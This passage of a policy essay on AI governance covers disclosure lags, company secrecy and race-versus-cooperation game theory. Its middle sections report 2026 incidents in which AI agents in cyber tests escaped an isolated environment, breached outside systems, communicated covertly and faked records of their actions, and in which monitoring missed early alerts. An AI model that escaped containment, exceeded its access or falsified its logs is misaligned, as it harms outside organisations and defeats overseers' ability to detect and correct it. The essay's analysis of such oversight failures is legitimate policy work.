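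Slow diffusion offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt AI. The two authors accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They base their case for coping with attackers on the balance between attack and defense, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They cite software tools that have long been far better than people at finding certain vulnerabilities. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to make systems safer. But the authors admit that computer worms upset the balance for a time, and they think AI could do so again.

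Resilience also requires ordinary government work, such as funding defenses for hospitals and power grids, coordinating agencies and warning people quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan write that accumulated veto points and excessive procedure have hobbled state capacity in the United States, and they call the country's resilience efforts so far underwhelming. They expect gradual change but still have a low opinion of the federal government's performance, which suggests that pessimism about institutions does not come mainly from expecting rapid AI progress.

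### The case that an intelligence explosion would compress decisions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people.

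To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would take three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

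Rapid AI progress is a problem for governments because it doesn't speed everything up equally. People don't think or learn any faster, and institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

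Hurried officials may make worse decisions because they consult fewer people and check less of the evidence, so rapid AI progress can make a government's response worse as well as late. The June suspension may be a small example, though nobody knows whether an interagency review would have changed the decision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they might use to take control of institutions. Institutions would then perform worse for a reason other than haste.

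MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is weakest on how quickly new ideas would change the physical world. They accept that progress would be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organizations take time to use what researchers discover. People who expect rapid diffusion reply, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that highly capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. They also argue that today's productivity figures are a poor guide to a world with such systems. That may be so, but then they can't cite those figures to support their own view either.

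Both sides could be partly right. Hospitals and schools might take decades to reorganize around AI, while a few laboratories and military programs change within months. Officials would then have plenty of time to work out most AI policy but very little to address the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Can rules that tighten automatically remove the lag?

A legislature can decide how to respond to a capability before it appears, by passing a law that applies stricter duties as soon as a model reaches a set level. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and places extra duties on its developer.

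Computing power is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect measure of capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls roughly threefold every year. Two years after a model just reaches the threshold, a developer could match its performance with about a ninth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, which reduces this problem but brings back some of the delay the automatic rule was meant to remove.

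A rule could instead depend on what a model does in tests, which is a more direct sign of danger. Governments and developers would need to agree beforehand on which results count as dangerous, and in June 2026 they had no such agreement about jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. With a scale like this, the government and Anthropic might have settled their dispute in less than 18 days. However, the companies drafting the scale have a stake in where its thresholds are set, so a government would need its own experts to check the scale and the scores.

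Automatic rules can therefore save much of the time spent on deciding, but less on the other stages. Someone still has to run the tests before release, and a test can miss a danger that its designers didn't think of. Agencies need trained staff when a model crosses the threshold, and developers need safeguards that work. If either is missing, officials will be under pressure to relax the rule, much as the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems when the standards weren't ready. A legislature can also raise the threshold, so an automatic rule will bind a developer only if those in power still support the rule when a model reaches the threshold.

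## Does secrecy inside AI companies delay the response?

A government can't respond to a danger inside an AI company until someone outside the company learns of it. Frontier developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. Officials who follow only the public models may therefore notice a danger months late.

Researchers call a company's own use of its models internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. OpenAI already had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. A developer may also gain more by keeping a system than by selling it, because the system can speed up the company's own research. Apollo worries that a system with goals its developers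 didn't intend could influence the design of its successors, and that a company could acquire great power without the public noticing.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that many developers' safety policies concentrate on testing a model before its public release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company.

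Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a new capability and its announcement. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, the best internal model would be 1.3 to 2.4 times ahead of what officials know about. If it doubles every four months, the internal model would be 1.7 to 4.8 times ahead:

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 and 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

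A given period of secrecy leaves officials further behind when progress is faster. But even nine months is short compared with the 39 months the EU spent negotiating its AI Act. Secrecy matters more for emergency measures that take only days, such as the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, which is a higher standard than powerful AI. He expects company leaders to hide AGI for longer than they hide today's models, while using it to build still better systems, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and the government slowing them down. He notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because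 they feared Congress would cut its funding.

Kokotajlo does expect the companies to tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group would decide which of their worries to act on. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that this group wrongly trusts a superhuman system. Even if the system were safe, the group would have unprecedented power and be tempted to abuse it.

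If he is right, secrecy would both delay the response and make it worse. The president could act within days, but on the advice of very few people, and Congress might not know there was anything to act on.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger because it would intensify the race to build AGI. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out whatever the American public knows. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not know about it. This comparison works less well for competition between American companies, which may not spy on each other as effectively as Soviet intelligence did. They could learn from an announcement that a method works and is worth copying.

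### Is more capable AI harder to hide?

Most of a company's motives for secrecy grow stronger as its models become more capable. A model that can do the work of a research team is more valuable to competitors and thieves, and one that does something alarming is more likely to attract regulators. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Secrets may also become easier to keep, because fewer people need to know about a company's research once it is automated.

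On the other hand, companies make money by releasing products. Capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also affect people outside the company, who have no reason to keep quiet. Several incidents in 2026 roughly test whether those effects reveal what a company is doing.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for solutions to the tests. CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model mainly responsible, and that the company did not intend it for the public.

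Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The effects of an internal model had therefore reached the outside world without showing where they came from. Identifying the source took four more days and a comparison of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's evidence.

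Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). In June, an OpenAI agent had reached confidential data in an Australian government health portal. Three House Democrats later complained that OpenAI had not reported this in time, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. In September, Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model.

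| Incident in 2026 | Event | Discovery by developer | Disclosure | Lag from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face told July 20, public told July 21 | 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal in Australia | June 18 | Unclear | Government told September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | After months, according to members of Congress | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
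| Google's Gemini incident | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | Three to five months |

These are only the incidents that came to light, so they can't show how often companies succeed in hiding one. Incidents that affect outsiders are also more likely to become public. If an internal model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research, no other company would have a breach to report.

### Late detection and deliberate concealment

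A company may be slow to disclose an incident because it hid it or because it didn't know about it. To tell which, we need to know when the company discovered the incident. OpenAI says that nearly all of the delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* passed before it made the connection, though the headline could suggest concealment. It told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and the public the next day.

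OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, however. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests two days later. The managers responsible for incidents still didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other.

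46 days passed between the first of these signs and the start of the breach. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company's leaders couldn't have told the government what they hadn't understood themselves, so a completely open company would have had much the same problem.

This was partly a failure of competence. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what its models could do. One of its automated review systems flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later applied it to records from the incident, so the company had a tool that could have warned it sooner. But detection may become harder as models improve. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that agents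 had successfully faked records of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

The Anthropic case also looks like late detection. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, that the company failed to detect the attacks for months. The Medicare case could plausibly be either late detection or late reporting. OpenAI may have found the intrusion only in early September and reported it quickly, since after July it went back through millions of records of earlier training and tests. But it may have known in June, which would mean it kept a foreign government uninformed for almost 12 weeks. The dates in the Gemini case leave the same uncertainty.

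A company can also disclose an incident promptly but withhold the details. OpenAI (2026) issued a public statement on July 21 and promised a technical report. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in the same magazine that by July 29 Hugging Face had published a detailed account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points. OpenAI's full report appeared on August 26, 37 days after the company had linked its models to the attack.

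Meanwhile, members of Congress had to ask for basic facts. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked why nobody had identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). A group of House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026)). In their letter, they also complained that OpenAI hadn't released the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar).

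Caution explains some of this delay. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face had to correct its own account several times, including how long the attack lasted and which outside parties were involved. But a company that decides what to publish and when can also use an investigation as an excuse to delay. In a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, ten representatives from both parties later objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting."

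### What would shorten the delay?

Leading Democrats on House committees have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The companies have no legal duty to agree, although a law could impose the same deadline.

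Whether the deadline would have helped in July depends on what counts as detection. If detection means the moment OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the deadline would have made little difference, because the company made a public statement within 48 hours anyway. If it means the alert on June 27, Congress would have had a report by June 29, 12 days before the breach began. A deadline that runs from such alerts would produce many reports about harmless anomalies, and some reports would be wrong. Officials would need enough technical staff to identify the serious reports, and companies would need to be able to correct a first report without being punished for honest mistakes.

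Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would set a 72-hour reporting deadline for outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each large developer, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" by that deadline. Developers would have to report major safety incidents themselves. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so its effect on disclosure would depend partly on which state duties it replaced.

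Outside evaluators can report only what a company lets them see. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face incident but asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That period excluded the warning signs of May, June and early July. OpenAI disclosed those signs in its own report, but the independent reviewers weren't asked to check that part of its account.

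Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and records, might have seen those signs as they appeared. They would still have had to recognize what the signs meant, which OpenAI's own responders failed to do in June. They would also need permission to take their concerns to the government. If the company can end their access at any time, they have a reason to be less critical.

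Whistleblower protection, which Anthropic's bill also includes, helps when employees know about a danger and their managers want to keep it quiet. It would have helped less in July, when the managers hadn't understood what was happening, although the team that noticed the agents in May might have taken its concerns elsewhere. Protection is most useful against the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo fears, but it is also hardest to provide there, because a company can easily guess who spoke out if only a few dozen people know about a project.

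Another limitation of incident reports is that officials receive them only after something has gone wrong. Kokotajlo wants companies to report capabilities as well. Once a model reached agreed scores on certain tests, its developer would have to publish the best results of its internal systems. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. The company would also publish its argument that the models were safe and let employees criticize it without prior approval. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed four related requirements for transparency and whistleblower protection.

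Under these proposals, officials could learn about a dangerous capability before it harmed anyone, but competitors and criminals would also learn about it sooner. Kokotajlo accepts that drawback because he thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking whether the systems were safe.

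## Do higher stakes lead to racing or to cooperation?

Kokotajlo can accept that openness would help competitors because he expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. Whether they will race that hard depends on what the winner would gain and what everyone would lose if an AI system escaped human control. Powerful AI increases both, so a forecast of it could be a reason to expect either a fiercer race or more interest in an agreement.

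### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

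The larger μ is, the more skill matters. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities often differ by several points, but a team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions. If μ is 0.5, the most reckless team has a good chance of winning.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

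Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his coauthors think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

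s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60 percent with five.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to do the same to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information can be safer than teams knowing only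 their own capabilities. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

This is a drawback of making developers publish their internal models' test scores, as Kokotajlo wants, since the scores would show competitors how close the race is. But the three researchers acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another. Their model also concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not whether they know a rival is keeping a promise.

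In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's victory at full enmity. The model therefore can't represent a catastrophe so bad that a government would rather lose the race than risk it.

### A game with two players

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it wins 10 and the other gets 0, unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 10, for an expected 5, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent. In a catastrophe, both governments lose L, whoever caused it.

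A lone racer can therefore expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L, or 8 − 0.2L. The table gives one government's expected payoffs.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −0.2L |
| Race | 8 − 0.2L | 3.5 − 0.3L |

If L is 5, a government that races gets 7 instead of 6 when its rival holds back, and 2 instead of −1 when its rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one as long as L is below 10.

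If L is 20, a government gets only 4 by racing against a rival that holds back, so it would rather hold back too. If its rival races, it gets −2.5 by racing and −4 by holding back. Each government therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer the outcome in which neither races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The governments are in this situation when L is between 10 and 35. Above 35, a government does better by holding back even if its rival races, because a second racer increases the danger too much.

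Even highly competent governments would race in a prisoner's dilemma. Each could understand the danger perfectly and make the best choice available to it, yet both would end up worse off than if they had held back. So predicting a race doesn't require a low opinion of the officials involved. To avoid this outcome, the governments would have to change the payoffs, for example with an enforceable penalty for racing. At L = 5, any penalty above 3 would make holding back the better choice for each government, whatever the other did.

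In the assurance game, governments can reach an agreement with much less trust when the shared danger is greater. At L = 12, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 85 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 43 percent at L = 20 and 11 percent at L = 30.

A larger prize has the opposite effect. Suppose winning is worth 20 instead of 10, so each government expects 10 if both race safely, while mutual restraint is still worth 6. At L = 20, a lone racer gets 12, and a government facing a racer gets 1 by racing and −4 by holding back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. L would have to exceed 50 before trust could solve the problem.

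Higher stakes could therefore lead to either more racing or less. If the prize, the value of restraint and the loss from catastrophe all double, the governments' choices stay the same. The outcome also depends on whether restraint means giving up the prize or only delaying it. If mutual restraint were worth 12 in the game with the larger prize, because both countries would still get safe AI a few years later, L would have to exceed only 20 instead of 50.

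The governments act on what they believe about the danger, and they may disagree. With the original prize and L = 20, a government that puts a lone racer's chance of catastrophe at 5 percent instead of 20 expects 8.5 from racing alone, so it races. The other government then does better by racing too, even though it fears catastrophe more, so a warning that convinces only one of them may not prevent a race.

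### How large does the danger have to be?

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple rule for when the dilemma turns into an assurance game. If a mutual pause is worth 0, winning is worth W and catastrophe costs D, the change comes when the probability of catastrophe reaches:

W / (W + D)

The probability of catastrophe has to reach 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

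The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because it compares pausing with racing when the rival has paused. But the fear of losing makes trust harder. In the example above with L = 20, suppose the loser of a race gets −10 instead of 0. To hold back, a government would then need to be 75 percent sure that its rival would too, instead of 43 percent.

A commenter on the post objected that leaders may have different stakes from their countries. If superintelligence could cure aging, a leader who gets it quickly might live far longer than one who waits, and for that chance the leader might accept a risk that looks unacceptable for the country.

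*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in capability between states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and if a state races and wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes all and technical uncertainty is low, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the loss from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gain from winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they need to trust each other in order to pause, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

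A large lead gives the two states different incentives. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both race or both pause, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard still prefers to race when the leader pauses, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake, unless catastrophe would be at least about 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would make a pause more attractive. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up after a 2023 summit in Britain. The letters and polls are better evidence about the views of scientists and the public than about those of the few officials who would decide whether to pause, and a government can fund a safety institute while also trying to win the race.

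Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, agree with them about the direction of the effect. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are greater than the advantage, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also reports that including existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models measures how large the danger is, or how large governments believe it to be.

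### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. He writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He considers a safety treaty unrealistic because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently, and so will have every reason to break the treaty.

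Aschenbrenner also gives safety as a reason for racing. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead has time to take precautions, whereas if two countries are level, neither can stop without falling behind. Once the United States was clearly ahead, he says, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

The model by Roussel and his coauthors gives this some support, since a country far enough ahead chooses to pause. But China, as the laggard, would have to accept a deal after watching the United States gain the power to dominate it, and until then it would have a strong reason to catch up or interfere. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States building a lead faster than China can respond.

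### Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. The advantage would be decisive only if capability rose too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and developers are most likely to lose control during such a rise. Even a successful American project would give a few people enormous power, which they could use against the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

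So the prize and the danger grow together, and Katzke and Futerman think this makes the race a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile for a government even if there is only about an 11 percent chance that its rival will cooperate too.

That result depends on valuing a lone victory at only 2. Anyone who thinks the winner would probably control its AI and gain more than it could from an agreement would value a lone victory above 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue for a low value by describing the dangers, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

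They also give an example in which a rational government races despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, it will choose to build and accept the 10 percent risk. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent to change that choice.

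Inspection could do this, but inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to weaken a state's defenses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason that arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centers that satellites can see. They admit that it would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. Satellites also can't show whether a large data center is training a superintelligence or running ordinary products.

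### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American bid for monopoly. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. A bid for monopoly, they argue, would provoke China, which would have to fear both that the bid would succeed and that it would cause an accident.

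The alternative they describe is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, then attack the data center's cooling or power, and finally bomb it. The three authors believe this is already roughly the situation, since data centers are vulnerable and very expensive to protect.

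In the two-player game, sabotage reduces a lone racer's expected payoff. At L = 5, racing alone brings 7. If a rival's sabotage succeeds half the time and leaves the racer with 2, the expected payoff drops to 4.5, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Unlike an agreement based on shared fear, deterrence could therefore hold racers back even if they don't take the danger of losing control seriously.

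Deterrence works only if a rival can tell when a project has become threatening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. OpenAI's own managers didn't understand what their agents were doing in early July, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misread a training run. A mistaken attack on a data center could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed escalation steps, remote data centers and inspections to limit that risk, so their proposal also needs some cooperation.

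They also recognize that a gamble could be tempting. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They warn that officials who fear falling behind in an AI race might accept a risk of at least 10 percent.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

The Baruch Plan was an early attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations' atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production. It could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan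 in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Although Aschenbrenner could cite this as evidence that rivals won't give up a decisive weapon, the United States had the kind of lead he recommends, a complete monopoly, and couldn't turn it into an agreement. The plan asked Soviet leaders to hold back while America still had the bomb, which would have put them close to the position of a country that restrains itself while its rival doesn't. It also required a closed state to admit foreign inspectors everywhere, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

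Higher stakes led to more racing in the case of the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of senior scientists advised the US government not to develop the weapon, partly because it could be used to kill civilians on a vast scale. President Truman approved the work in January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, and the Soviet Union built its own hydrogen bomb.

Nuclear history also gives only limited support to the idea that states will sabotage a threatening project. Hendrycks and his coauthors mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States let a hostile state get the bomb. Hendrycks and his coauthors can point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, but Iran was much weaker than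 its adversaries.

Cooperation came later, when each superpower could destroy the other. The year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two governments set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 the two superpowers limited their long-range missiles and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both sides vulnerable by restricting missile defenses. By then each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, without inspectors, which made the agreements easier to check. This fits the assurance game well, because the shared danger had become obvious and each side could see what the other was doing.

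But the test ban came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and by then the race had produced tens of thousands of warheads. The treaties managed a dangerous balance that already existed. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, an agreement would have to work before anyone built superintelligence. Governments would also have to act on a danger that many experts still dispute, whereas everyone knew after Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon could do.

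### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries would discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

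Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he added that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In his speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also made clear that the two countries would keep competing.

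After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. The US broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

The governments have therefore found some common interests despite their rivalry. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would help both even if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But none of these commitments would slow AI development in either country, so they resemble the 1963 communications link more than the treaties that limited weapons.

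The US government has openly rejected stronger limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Stan. China's Foreign Ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

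China's support for a UN role doesn't show that it would slow down, since a government can favor international rules and still hope to catch up under them. The Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could start a race. American officials who had wrongly assumed that China was already racing would then have little chance of discovering their mistake, because China's response to the sprint would look much like the behavior they had expected.

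### What developers have offered each other

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

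In this case, competition weakened a safety commitment at a company that takes catastrophic risk seriously. The change fits the model by Roussel and his coauthors, in which a state with a large lead can risk a pause but one with a close rival often can't. If each company will stop only when it is well ahead, none will stop while they are evenly matched.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies accept independent evaluators inside their organisations, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries seek to cooperate. In 2024 he had urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's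 commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

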